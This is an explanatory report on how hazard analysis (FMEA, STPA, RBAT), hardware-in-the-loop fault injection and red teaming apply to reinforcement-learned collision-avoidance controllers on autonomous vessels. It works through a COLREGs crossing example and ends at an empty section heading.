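# Evaluating Learned Controllers for Autonomous Vessels with Maritime and Naval Hazard Analysis and Red Teaming

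## Background: learned controllers, hazard analysis and red teaming at sea

An autonomous vessel is a ship or boat on which software makes control decisions for some functions, under stated conditions, without human intervention. Engineers can write the rules for these decisions or train the software on data or simulated experience. Software trained to make these decisions is called a learned controller.

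Evaluating a controller means finding out how it could cause harm before it does. The shipping industry and navies have long used hazard analysis and red teaming to do this for other dangerous systems. In hazard analysis, specialists follow a set procedure to identify situations that could harm people, property or the environment, and what could cause them. In red teaming, a group independent of the developers acts as the opponent and tries to make the system fail. Both practices developed around human crews and equipment that engineers had designed part by part, so it is not obvious how much of either applies to a learned controller.

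### From sensor to rudder

Software that steers a ship works in a loop. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces this loop from the sensors to the ship's motion and back. Radar gives the bearing and distance of other vessels. The automatic identification system (AIS) is a radio service through which ships report their identity, position, course and speed. Cameras supply detail, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, maps the surroundings at short range. None of these is enough alone, since haze obscures a camera's view, waves clutter the radar picture, and AIS misses any ship whose crew has switched off the transponder. Fusion software therefore combines the readings into tracks, each an estimate of where one nearby object is and how it is moving.

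The system builds situational awareness from the tracks. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) use the term for autonomous ships to mean perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means and projecting where it will be in the near future. A collision-avoidance module then compares the projected paths and chooses a new course, a new speed or a series of waypoints. Guidance and control software turns this manoeuvre into rudder angle and engine power. The ship responds, slowly if it is large, and the sensors detect the changed scene.

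Learning can be used at any link in this chain. A neural network trained on labelled images can find ships and buoys in a camera picture, and one trained on old AIS records can forecast where a ship will go next. A network can also choose the manoeuvre. It helps to distinguish learned perception from learned decision-making, because perception errors are easier to confirm. If a detector labels a fishing boat as a buoy, anyone with binoculars can see the mistake. Whether a controller was right to turn ten degrees to starboard often becomes clear only later in the encounter. Several other manoeuvres might have worked as well, and a bad one can still end harmlessly if the officer on the other ship is alert.

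### What is in service in late 2026

Learned perception is already sold commercially. The camera-based systems that Liu and colleagues describe include HiNAS, a navigation assistant from the Korean firm Avikus that combines AI with several sensors to recognise obstacles. It is now on board ore carriers, container ships and gas carriers. In June 2026 The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reported that the system had type approval from DNV, a society that certifies ships and their equipment, and came as standard on new ships from HD Hyundai. The same article described most of the recent AI navigation systems as aids to the bridge team. An unmanned bridge, for stretches of open ocean with light traffic, was only under study. HiNAS also offers collision avoidance, but a product can use a trained network to recognise ships without using one to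 choose the manoeuvre.

Even in perception, learned components mostly supplement older equipment. In August 2026 the machine-vision company SEA.AI agreed to add its software to an Anschütz navigation suite. MarineLink's *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026) still called radar, electronic charts and AIS the backbone of collision avoidance.

Some ships go beyond assistance. The Nippon Foundation (2026), which runs the Japanese programme MEGURI2040, reports that a passenger ferry, a container ship and a roll-on/roll-off cargo ship passed inspection as autonomous vessels between December 2025 and March 2026 and entered commercial operation. The ferry, which can carry 500 passengers, operates at what the foundation calls a "Level 4-equivalent", meaning a fully automated voyage, without human intervention, in designated waters. The label describes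 how work is divided between crew and software, so a ship could qualify with hand-written rules and no learned decision-making.

Naval vessels are harder to assess from public information. In September 2026, the US Navy announced contracts for 30 medium unmanned surface vessels, according to *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (Ceder, 2026). On 8 October, the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier strike group became the first to deploy with a vessel of that class. *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Navy would not say which model it was when asked, so the public record does not show what kind of software steers it. Smaller uncrewed craft already survey seabeds and inspect pipelines, but *Autonomy Offshore* (Reiner, 2026) describes them as running under remote control or on pre-programmed missions, neither of which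 requires a learned controller.

Learned decision-making is still mostly at the research stage. The best public evidence for it comes from simulators and a few trials on the water.

### Reinforcement learning

Researchers usually train such controllers by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on a large scale. At each step the controller receives an observation, for instance its own speed and the positions of nearby ships, and puts out an action, such as a new heading. The simulator moves everything forward and returns a reward, a number that the designers have defined so that good behaviour scores high. The policy is the function that maps observations to actions. In practice it is a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it so as to raise the expected value of

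r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody has to write the instruction "turn right for a ship on the right". If the trained policy does so, the reason is that turning right paid.

In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took a policy of this sort from the simulator to open water. The policy observes charts, satellite positioning, AIS and radar, and chooses one of eighteen heading commands. Its reward increases with progress towards the goal and on arrival, and decreases slightly with each step and sharply with a collision. In simulation, the policy reached its goal in 93 per cent of runs along a coastline and 90 per cent of runs into a port. They then installed it, with no further training, on a 17-ton vessel travelling at 10 knots, and they report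 a voyage without collisions. To their knowledge, nobody had done this with a vessel of that size.

Simulating the coastline and fixed obstacles made the trial less risky, as did having a qualified operator in the cabin ready to take over. The other ships were real. A hand-written check ruled out any heading that would soon lead to a collision, so the system combined the learned network with a conventional component. Other groups have studied narrower tasks. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), for example, concerns a craft that collects floating waste.

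The design of the reward also affects what should count as a failure. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning based Integrated Decision Making and Control*, Lin, Szenher and colleagues (2024) worked only in simulation and trained a controller that adjusts the thrust of two propellers. Their reward encourages the vessel to follow the collision regulations but does not penalise other manoeuvres that keep it safe. They argue that the regulations can demand conflicting actions when several vessels meet, and that buoys may leave too little room to comply. A tester who counted every departure from the regulations as a failure would be marking down behaviour that the designers wanted.

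### A crossing encounter

The COLREGs are the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. When two power-driven vessels in sight of one another are crossing and risk colliding, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side is the give-way vessel. It must keep clear, acting early and substantially, and avoid passing ahead of the other if circumstances allow. The other, the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed. But it may act once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, and it must act when the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision by itself.

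A simple example illustrates the roles and serves as a test case for every method. Own ship heads north at 6 metres per second, or about 12 knots. Another ship, 2,000 metres ahead and 2,000 metres to starboard, heads west at the same speed. Both have engines, the water is open and visibility is good. Own ship must give way because the other ship is on its starboard side.

Navigators measure the danger by the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) and the distance at that point (DCPA). Let *p* be the position of the other ship minus that of own ship, and *v* the velocity of own ship minus that of the other. These are the conventions of Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*. If neither ship changes course or speed, the distance between them after *t* seconds is |*p* − *vt*|. It is smallest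 when

TCPA = (*p* · *v*) / |*v*|²

and at that moment it equals

DCPA = |*p* − *v* × TCPA|.

With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, *p* is (2,000, 2,000) metres. Own ship's velocity is (0, 6) and the other's is (−6, 0), so *v* is (6, 6) metres per second. The product *p* · *v* is 24,000 and |*v*|² is 72, which gives a TCPA of about 333 seconds. The DCPA is zero, because by then each ship will have covered 2,000 metres and they will be in the same place. Until then, a lookout on own ship sees the other grow larger at a steady 45 degrees off the bow.

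If own ship immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard and keeps its speed, the same formulas, which ignore the time a real ship needs to turn, give a closest distance of about 730 metres, with own ship passing behind the other. If it waits 200 seconds before making the same turn, the distance falls to about 290 metres, so a correct action can become a poor one if taken late.

TCPA and DCPA assume that both ships hold their course and speed, but the give-way vessel is required to manoeuvre. The two values can warn of a collision risk, but a controller still has to choose the manoeuvre. Patil and colleagues' planner, which is not learned, considers another ship only when both values fall below set thresholds. It then rules out velocities that would lead to a collision or to a pass on the side the COLREGs forbid, and picks the remaining velocity closest to the intended one. An engineer can work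 out from the equations why the ship turned. Patil and colleagues list limited transparency and the need for large amounts of training data among the obstacles to deploying learned policies.

The published learned controllers would handle this crossing very differently. Lin and colleagues discard lidar returns from beyond 20 metres, which suits a small craft among buoys. Here the two ships close at about 8.5 metres per second, so a controller with that limit would first detect the other ship little more than two seconds before impact. Cui and colleagues use radar and AIS, which have a much longer range. But their hand-written check covers only the next few control steps, five in their example, and their real vessel took one step per second. With those settings, the check would not reject any action because of this collision for the first 328 seconds, so giving way in good time would depend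 entirely on the policy.

### Where the two traditions come from

Hazard analysis owes much to military reliability work. In 1949 the US military issued a procedure for what became failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a worksheet listing each part's failure modes with their causes, effects and safeguards. In the early 1960s, engineers on the Minuteman missile programme added fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. In process engineering, teams at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries examined each section of a plant's pipework and asked what would follow from no flow, more flow or reverse flow. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed much later, covers unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken parts.

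The shipping industry adopted these methods and is now applying them to autonomy. The classification society ABS plans to use hazard identification and functional safety analysis, alongside the MASS Code, in the unmanned-bridge study that The Maritime Executive reported. The MASS Code is the International Maritime Organization's 2026 safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships.

Red teaming descends from war games. Prussian officers in the 1820s fought battles on maps against a live opponent, with an umpire to settle the results. The US Naval War College took up war gaming in the 1880s, and between the world wars the US Navy divided its fleet into opposing sides for exercises at sea. The name dates from the Cold War, when American planners used red for the Soviet side.

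The term "red team" now covers at least three activities, and people from different professions can use it without noticing that they mean different things. In an opposing-force exercise, sailors or vessels act as the enemy and adapt their tactics to what they see. In the crossing example, a hostile captain would command the westbound ship and might speed up just as own ship turns to pass behind. In a security penetration test, authorised attackers try to break into the computers and networks on board. They might alter the AIS data so that the westbound ship appears a kilometre from its true position, and they would report how they got in. The red teaming of AI models developed around chatbots and image classifiers. People or programs search for inputs on which a trained model behaves badly even though nobody has tampered with it. For a policy that steers a ship, the input is a traffic situation,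 so the searchers would vary the speed, angle and distance of the westbound ship until they found a crossing in which own ship fails to give way.

These activities expose different weaknesses, so a vessel that has passed one may never have been tested for the weaknesses the others expose. For example, a vessel whose network keeps out intruders can still have a learned policy that turns it the wrong way.

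Hazard analysis and red teaming also rest on different assumptions about failure. An FMEA of own ship's steering gear can start from a list of failures: the pump loses pressure, a valve sticks, or the rudder-angle sensor drifts. Engineers can draw up this list because they designed the parts and know how such parts break. A learned policy can fail with every component working, for example by holding its course for all 333 seconds. For each method, we therefore ask whether it assumes that failure modes are fixed and can be listed, and how much of it still works if they cannot.

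## Listing failures and provoking them at sea

On ships where a failure could kill people, engineers check the FMEA worksheet by deliberately causing the failures it lists. This practice is most developed on vessels that hold their position by computer. It suits the conventional control software on these vessels well, but a learned controller fits only some rows of the worksheet.

### Filling in the worksheet

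The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) sets out a full set of steps. Engineers first define what each part of the system does, under what conditions and for how long, and what would count as a failure. They then diagram which parts depend on which and list each part's failure modes. To avoid missing any, they check each output against a set of typical failures. The part might start too early, fail to start on time, work only intermittently, fail to stop, stop while the crew still needs it, or perform poorly. A seventh category covers failures peculiar to the system.

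Next the analysts trace the effects of each failure mode on the part itself, on the assembly it belongs to and on the whole system. They assume that nothing else has failed, but if the crew would have no way of noticing the failure, they also ask what would happen if something else failed. They rate severity by the worst possible consequence, from catastrophic (a death or the loss of the ship) through critical and marginal to minor (an unscheduled repair). Finally they record how the crew would detect the failure, which safeguards would limit its effects and what design change would remove it.

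*Hardware-in-the-loop testing of marine control systems* (Skjetne and Egeland, 2006) distinguishes faults, failures and failure modes using the example of a thruster (a propeller that can push a ship sideways) that has lost a blade. The missing blade is the fault. The failure is that the thruster can no longer produce the specified thrust. The failure mode is what an observer would measure from outside, in this case less thrust than the computer commanded. A worn gearbox might produce the same failure mode. Skjetne and Egeland argue that because many faults lead to the same few modes, testers can work with a "manageable set" of modes and need not reproduce every fault.

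The Department of Defense also gives a formula for ranking the rows. The criticality of a failure mode is

C = β × α × λ × t

where λ is the part's failure rate and t is its operating time. The mode ratio α is the share of the part's failures that take this form, so if the engineers have listed every mode, the ratios for a part add up to one. The effect probability β is the chance that the failure mode, once it occurs, leads to the loss given in the severity rating.

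Suppose a vessel works beside an oil platform for 12 hours with a thruster that fails 50 times per million hours, in one of three ways. All three count as catastrophic because the vessel could strike the platform. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the table.

| Failure mode | Mode ratio α | Effect probability β | Criticality (expected losses per million 12-hour operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
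| No thrust | 0.6 | 0.01 | 3.6 |
| Reduced thrust | 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Stuck at full thrust | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12 |

For the bottom row, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.00005 × 12, or 12 in a million. A complete loss of thrust is six times as common, but the other thrusters can usually make up for it. A thruster stuck at full power keeps pushing the vessel until somebody stops it, so the engineers should deal with that failure mode first. In the rest of the row, they would write that the crew can detect the failure from the gap between commanded and measured thrust, that the safeguard is an emergency stop at the control station, and that a better design would make thrust drop to zero when the thruster fails.

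The Department of Defense advises engineers to use such numbers only to set priorities, because analysts often estimate β by judgement. It also states that the standard "does not apply to software". Engineers can look up or measure the rates at which bearings wear and relays stick, but software doesn't fail in these ways.

### Ships that hold their position

Dynamic positioning (DP) keeps a vessel in place without an anchor. A computer compares the vessel's position and heading with those the operator set, and commands the thrusters to counter wind, waves and current. Drilling rigs and diving-support vessels rely on DP. If one drifts, it can tear equipment away from a well or pull on a diver's air supply.

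IMO's *Guidelines for Vessels and Units with Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2017) divides these vessels into three equipment classes by which single failures they must survive. A class 1 vessel may lose position after a single fault. A class 2 vessel must hold position after a fault in any active component, such as a generator, thruster, switchboard or communication network, but its designers may normally assume that well-protected pipes and cables will not fail. A class 3 vessel must also hold position after a failure in these pipes or cables, or a fire or flood in any one compartment. In classes 2 and 3, a single slip by the operator counts as a fault if it is reasonably probable.

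Engineers use the FMEA to identify the worst-case failure, the single fault that would most reduce the vessel's ability to hold position. The designers specify the capability that must remain after it. Suppose a class 2 vessel has six thrusters, each able to produce 200 kilonewtons, and two separate switchboards that power three thrusters each. The worst-case failure is the loss of a switchboard, which leaves at most 600 kilonewtons. The vessel may therefore work only while holding position in the current weather takes less than that, although it normally has 1,200 available. IMO asks for software on board that repeats this check continuously and raises an alarm if the vessel could no longer hold position after its worst-case failure, even if all six thrusters are working.

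The calculation holds only if the crew has set up the machinery as the analysis assumes. If they connect the two switchboards and the breaker between them fails to open, a short circuit on one could black out both. The Marine Technology Society's *DP Operations Guidance Part 1* (2021) therefore gives each vessel one "critical activity mode", the configuration in which no single failure should have effects beyond the worst case.

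The industry is still working to make the list of failures more complete, even though thrusters and switchboards have been in use for decades. Offshore Engineer's *New Guidance on DP Systems* (2019) reported that the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA) had published a guide to DP components and how they might fail, partly because companies regularly reported unexpected events that put station-keeping at risk. Offshore Engineer's *OCIMF Publishes New Guidance on DP System Failures* (2020) reported that an oil companies' forum had issued a paper on identifying failures more completely. The most recent revision of IMCA's *Code of practice on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)* (2024) added a checklist.

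### Proving trials

IMO expects the owner of a class 2 or 3 vessel to confirm the FMEA through proving trials. Engineers cause a failure listed in the worksheet and compare the result with the effect they predicted. On the six-thruster vessel, they would trip one switchboard and check whether the remaining three thrusters hold the vessel in place, whether the right alarms sound and whether anything else stops. If a cooling pump for the remaining thrusters draws power from the tripped switchboard, the worksheet was wrong, and the real worst-case failure is larger than the designers intended.

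Trials can also expose hidden failures. For example, a standby generator that will not start looks the same as a working one until someone needs it. The IMO asks for monitoring wherever the FMEA shows that a hidden failure would remove a backup.

Owners repeat the complete tests at least every five years and test the important systems every year. They must also survey the vessel and run any necessary tests after a significant repair or alteration. IMCA warns that an FMEA goes out of date as hardware, software and operating procedures change. Retraining a learned controller would be a change of this kind, even if it altered only the network's weights.

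Vessels that have been through all this still have problems. IMCA's *DP conference 2025 final report* (2025) lists 217 reports for 2024, of which 59 concerned incidents, IMCA's most serious category. Most of the 217 came from class 2 and 3 vessels. IMCA's *News in brief from the DP Committee* (2025) lists another 227 reports for part of 2025. The main cause was thrusters or propulsion in 60 of them, power in 44, the computer in 33 and position references in 30. Calculating a failure rate from these counts would require knowing how many hours the vessels worked and how many events went unreported. But computers clearly cause problems fairly often, even in an industry that relies on conventional control software.

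### Running the real computer on a simulated ship

Proving trials can test only part of what a control computer does. Engineers at sea can switch the computer off and check that the backup takes over, but they cannot easily make a position sensor drift by a metre a minute, or try the same failure in fifty kinds of weather. IMO asks the software's makers to follow a recognised quality standard when writing it.

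Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing covers much of what the trials miss. Engineers connect the real control computer, with its software and operator screens, to a second computer that simulates the ship. The simulator calculates how wind, waves and thrusters move the vessel, and sends the control computer the readings that real sensors would have produced. The control computer sends back thruster commands, the simulator applies them to its model, and the cycle repeats in real time. Skjetne and Egeland ask that the simulator's time steps and the connection delays each be shorter than a tenth of the control computer's sampling interval. Otherwise the test setup might add lags that the real ship does not have.

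The engineers can then corrupt any signal, which is a form of fault injection. In Skjetne and Egeland's list, a signal can disappear, freeze, jump, drift away from the true value, pick up noise or a constant error, or arrive too slowly. Suppose three sensors report the vessel's position and the software discards any one that disagrees with the other two. If the tester makes one sensor drift, the software should discard it and raise an alarm. But if two drift together, the software may discard the only correct one, in which case the thrusters will push the vessel off position while the screens show it holding steady. IMO asks for three position references on class 2 and 3 vessels, and does not allow all three to be of the same type.

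In 2009 Marine Cybernetics, the Norwegian company where Skjetne and Egeland worked, used this method on three new drilling rigs for Maersk. Mazerov (2011), in *HIL merges risk-free testing, virtual drilling*, reports that it began as a trial on one rig's DP system. When the trial revealed failures, Maersk extended the testing to power management and then to the drilling controls. Mazerov says that building a model of a vessel took about three months, followed by three to five weeks of testing, a period for corrections and a final retest. The maker of the drilling controls had already done a lot of similar testing internally, but one of its directors said that having outsiders investigate the software had led to a better product. Maersk's lead engineer said that two to three per cent of the failures needed correcting for safety reasons.

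Marine Cybernetics is now part of DNV. DNV's *HIL Testing for Offshore Systems* reports more than 14,000 issues in more than 500 control systems since 2002, or about 28 per system. If the Maersk engineer's percentage held for all these issues, there would be a little under one safety problem per system, which is a lot for equipment that lives depend on. However, DNV sells this service, and neither account compares vessels that had HIL testing with vessels that did not. The figures are good evidence that the method finds faults, but they cannot show how many accidents it has prevented. Neither account mentions a learned controller.

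### A worksheet for the learned controller

If own ship in the crossing example had a learned collision-avoidance controller that used both AIS and radar, like the policy of Cui and colleagues, part of the controller's worksheet might look like this.

| Failure mode | Effect in the crossing | Detection and safeguards | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar signal lost | Any ship without AIS disappears from the traffic picture | Signal alarm, second radar, lookout | Disconnect the radar |
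| AIS report frozen for 100 seconds | A collision course looks like a miss of about 420 metres | Check on the age of each report, comparison with radar | Keep repeating an old report |
| AIS reports 10 seconds late | A collision course looks like a miss of about 40 metres | Time stamps, comparison with radar | Delay the reports |
| Control computer stops | The rudder stays where it was | Timer that notices the silence, backup computer, operator | Cut the power |
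| Policy chooses a wrong manoeuvre | Anything from a late turn to a collision | No fault alarm, because nothing has broken | No single test |

The frozen report shows why it is worth working out a failure's effects. Suppose the westbound ship's report freezes at the start and own ship's software treats it as current. After 100 seconds, own ship has moved 600 metres north, while the other ship still appears to be where it began. The software therefore computes a relative position of (2,000, 1,400) metres when the true one is (1,400, 1,400). With the relative velocity unchanged, the formulas give a TCPA of 283 seconds and a DCPA of 424 metres, but the true values are 233 seconds and zero. The software predicts that own ship will pass comfortably ahead of the other ship when the two are actually on course to collide.

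The first four failure modes in the table could come from a DP worksheet, and engineers can inject the faults in the same way. The simulator would need other ships as well as wind and waves, but the real controller could still run against it. Another advantage of HIL testing is that testers look only at inputs and outputs. This lets manufacturers of offshore systems keep their code confidential, and it also lets engineers test a learned policy without having to interpret the network.

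How much engineers can conclude from these tests depends on whether ordinary software handles the fault before it reaches the policy. If that software detects that an AIS report is too old, rejects it and calls the operator, engineers can test the response much as they would on a DP vessel. If the policy has to keep steering with damaged data, it may react differently in another encounter. For example, a network may not be able to distinguish a blank radar picture from an empty sea. When a DP vessel loses three thrusters, engineers can calculate the remaining force and predict whether the vessel will hold position in untested weather, but they have no comparable calculation for a policy that has lost its radar.

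The wrong manoeuvre is harder to define as a failure than a thruster fault. Engineers can check whether thrust is close to the commanded value, but a departure from the COLREGs may be intended, as with Lin and colleagues' controller. Even if they settled on a definition, such as passing less than 500 metres from the other ship, they could not work out the criticality, because they know only one of its four factors, the operating time.

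The failure rate is missing because a policy does not wear out. If it always gives the same command for the same observation, its error rate depends on how often traffic produces encounters that it handles badly. The same policy could have one rate in mid-ocean and a very different one off a busy port, and estimating either is a separate statistical problem. The mode ratios are missing because they add up to one only when the list of failure modes is complete. Engineers could list turning to port, turning late, turning too little, turning back too soon and never turning, and they would have no way of knowing what they had left out. The effect probability depends partly on how the officer of the westbound ship responds.

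When failure rates are unavailable, the Department of Defense allows analysts to choose a probability level instead, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". For a new type of pump, they can base that choice on similar pumps. Rating a learned controller's choice of the wrong manoeuvre as "remote" would be little more than a guess.

Engineers could list every command that Cui and colleagues' policy can give, but they would still have to find the situations in which each one is a mistake. The policy chooses from only eighteen heading commands, and the Department of Defense has a version of FMEA for complex systems that starts from a system's outputs instead of its parts. Starting from outputs is of some help, and STPA develops the idea much further by examining commands in their context. For example, thirty degrees to starboard is a good answer to the crossing, but it could be dangerous if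 a third ship were overtaking on that side.

The worksheet also has a column for causes, but the policy's are less definite than a missing propeller blade. The training may have included too few crossings at this angle, the reward for turning early may have been too small, or the network may respond to some detail of the radar picture that no one has noticed. With the thruster, engineers could ignore most of the faults because so many of them led to the same few failure modes. If they do the same with the policy, they are left with a single entry, "wrong manoeuvre", from which they can't work out what to repair or what fault to inject.

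Skjetne and Egeland call a function testable only if, for each way it could behave, some set of inputs produces that behaviour and the outputs reveal it. To produce a frozen AIS report, the tester can simply freeze the report. But to make the policy choose a wrong manoeuvre with every component working, the tester would already have to know of an encounter that it handles wrongly. If own ship turned to starboard in good time in the standard crossing, the test would show that the policy can handle that crossing, but not what it does if the westbound ship is travelling at 7 metres per second instead of 6, or if there is a fishing boat where own ship needs to turn.

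## Finding unsafe commands as well as broken parts

The worksheet for the learned controller had one row to cover all the wrong decisions the policy might make. Engineers can divide that row using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats safety as a control problem and starts from a system's commands instead of its parts. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains that an accident can result from a broken part, an outside disturbance or an abnormal interaction between components.

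### The four steps

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In the crossing encounter, the losses are death, injury and damage to either ship. The hazard is that own ship comes too close to another vessel. Analysts have to define "too close", and this example uses an illustrative distance of 500 metres.

They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process, with arrows for commands and feedback. On own ship, the policy sends a heading to the autopilot, the autopilot moves the rudder and the ship turns. Radar and AIS readings return to the policy through the fusion software. A remote operator watches the same traffic picture and can take over. The diagram also includes the officer of the westbound ship, who has no connection to own ship's computers but will react to what own ship does.

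The third step is to identify the unsafe control actions. For every command, the analysts ask whether it could lead to a hazard if the controller withholds it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. For each unsafe control action, they record the controller, the type, the command and the context. The context is essential because almost no heading is dangerous in itself. The table has one entry of each type for the policy, with distances that again do not account for the time a ship needs to turn.

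| Type | What the policy does in the crossing | Closest distance | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Holds its course | 0 m | Turn if own ship must give way and the DCPA is below 500 m |
| Given | Turns 30° to port at once | 730 m, or 0 m if the other ship turns 30° to starboard at the same moment | Do not turn to port for a ship crossing from starboard |
| Too late | Turns 30° to starboard after 200 seconds | 290 m | Start a 30° turn while the TCPA is at least 228 seconds |
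| Stopped too soon | Turns 30° to starboard at once, then back to north after 100 seconds | 270 m | Return to north only if the DCPA would then be at least 500 m |

The port turn shows why the westbound officer belongs in the diagram. If the westbound ship holds its course, turning to port leaves the ships as far apart as turning to starboard, so a tester who measured only distance would accept it. But own ship would be crossing ahead of the westbound ship, whose worried officer would probably turn to starboard, because the COLREGs discourage a stand-on vessel from turning to port for a ship on its port side. Either turn would work alone, but if both ships make them together, they are back on a collision course, although nothing has broken on either ship. If both ships had turned to starboard, they would have passed about 1,400 metres apart.

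In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain what could cause each unsafe control action and why a safe command might not take effect. The policy might turn late because a frozen AIS report makes a collision course look safe, or because its training included few crossings at this angle, even though its data is accurate. It might also order the turn in time, but the autopilot might not carry it out because someone left it in manual mode. The operator might see the other ship and assume that the software is about to act. An FMEA of the equipment would probably include the frozen report, but the autopilot's mode and the operator's assumption are easier to miss because no part has failed.

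Analysts normally explain an unsafe command by examining the controller's process model, which is its internal picture of whatever it controls. They can read the variables that make up this model in hand-written software. If the controller is a learned policy, they can check which tracks it received but can't easily tell how the network used them, so this part of the loss scenario remains vague even when the unsafe command is well defined.

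### Turning the rows into tests

The requirements in the table refer only to positions, speeds and headings, so a tester can check them in a hardware-in-the-loop test without inspecting the network's internals. The 228-second figure, for example, comes from the ships' geometry. If own ship waits until the TCPA is shorter than that, a 30-degree turn no longer keeps the ships 500 metres apart. Engineers can also write the requirements in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and when, so that a computer can check each run.

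Writing requirements also makes designers and testers decide in advance what counts as a failure. Lin and colleagues' controller may depart from the COLREGs to stay safe, so its designers and testers would need to state in the rule about port turns when that exception applies.

STPA therefore gives engineers much more precise descriptions of "wrong manoeuvre" than an FMEA does, but each description applies only in its own context. Shallow water or a third ship overtaking to starboard would each need another row.

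### A version for autonomous ships

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned DNV to develop a related method, the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which the MASS Code lists alongside STPA. EMSA wanted a common method because, without specific rules for autonomous ships, national administrations might apply different levels of safety. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) sets out 19 steps in five parts.

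In the first part, analysts describe how the ship uses automation. They break its mission into phases, operations, functions and control actions until a single human or piece of software is responsible for each action. In the crossing, the policy is responsible for the action of choosing a heading.

In the second part, the hazard analysis, analysts check each action against eight guidewords that expand STPA's four types. "Too much/too little" would cover a turn of only ten degrees, and "not followed/rejected" would cover the autopilot that ignores a valid order. Since there are also six kinds of cause, a single function could have 48 combinations, and Kvinnesland and colleagues let analysts merge those with the same outcome and safeguards. For each remaining scenario, the analysts rate the worst credible outcome from negligible to catastrophic, assuming nothing intervenes. They also rate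 exposure, or how often the conditions for the accident are present. For example, exposure to other ships is high if they are nearby for more than a tenth of the operating time in that phase.

In the third part, the analysts examine what could stop the unsafe condition from becoming an accident. In the fourth, they read the risk from a matrix that combines severity, exposure and the effectiveness of these safeguards. In the fifth, they decide what to change. They must reduce a high risk whatever the cost and a medium risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A low risk needs no action.

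Ranking hazards by severity alone can put the wrong one first. Kvinnesland and colleagues compare two collisions in harbour, one with another ship and one with a kayak. A speed limit of five knots may make the ship collision survivable, but a slow ship can still kill a kayaker. Radar may also miss the kayak, so fewer safeguards would work. The risk that remains after safeguards can therefore be greater for the kayak collision, even though the ship meets kayaks less often than other ships and the worst ship collision would kill more people.

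The safeguard rating depends on the number of independent safeguards. Fault detection built into the controller earns "moderate" at most. One independent safeguard raises this to "medium", two to "high", three to "very high" and four to "extremely high". Without built-in fault detection, each rating drops by one level. A safeguard counts only if it would work whatever caused the unsafe condition, and software cannot count as a safeguard against its own mistakes.

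For the late turn, an analyst might propose three measures: a separate collision-avoidance system that detects the westbound ship by radar and starts an evasive manoeuvre, an operator who notices the ship on a camera and takes over, and an operator who responds to an alarm from the same radar. Kvinnesland and colleagues would credit only two of these, because the separate system and the alarm would both fail if the radar missed the ship. They apply the same limit in their own example, a ship without a valid voyage plan, where they credit two of three proposed measures and arrive at a medium risk. A joystick and an emergency stop would not raise the rating for the late turn either, because the autonomous vessel can still manoeuvre and neither control helps until someone has noticed the danger.

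### Why RBAT leaves out failure probabilities

RBAT's developers also lacked a failure rate. EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021) set aside the usual definition of risk, probability times consequence, because most of the new risks would come from software and their probability was "inherently difficult to predict". At that stage the method used only severity and the effectiveness of safeguards. DNV added exposure later. Hoem and Kvinnesland (2025) explain in *RBAT Part 3 Method development* that a software flaw is typically present from the start or introduced by a modification, and stays hidden until particular circumstances reveal it.

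Kvinnesland and colleagues class all software failures as systematic or systemic. A systematic failure comes from a mistake, such as a programming error or an incomplete specification. A systemic failure can occur when every component works as specified, for instance because nobody specified a response to an unexpected input. RBAT has no separate category for learned software, but these two categories include a system's inability to handle traffic, wind or waves, so a policy that turns late in an unfamiliar crossing would fit there.

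This classification matters for a learned controller because installing a second computer with the same policy would protect the ship against a broken processor, but both copies would turn late in the same crossing. Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend functional diversity, which means solving the same problem in different ways. They add that software able to catch every failure of the controller may need to be as advanced as the controller itself. Some hazards can be handled more simply. For example, an emergency shutdown system steps in when its own sensors show that a critical limit has been passed, without checking the controller's reasoning.

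Leaving out likelihood avoids false precision but also removes information a buyer or regulator would want. If one policy turns late in one crossing out of ten and another in one out of a million, the standard RBAT procedure gives them the same rating as long as severity, exposure and safeguards are the same. Developers may argue for a lower risk if they can document better performance, but Kvinnesland and colleagues leave open how to prove it.

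### Following hazards back into training

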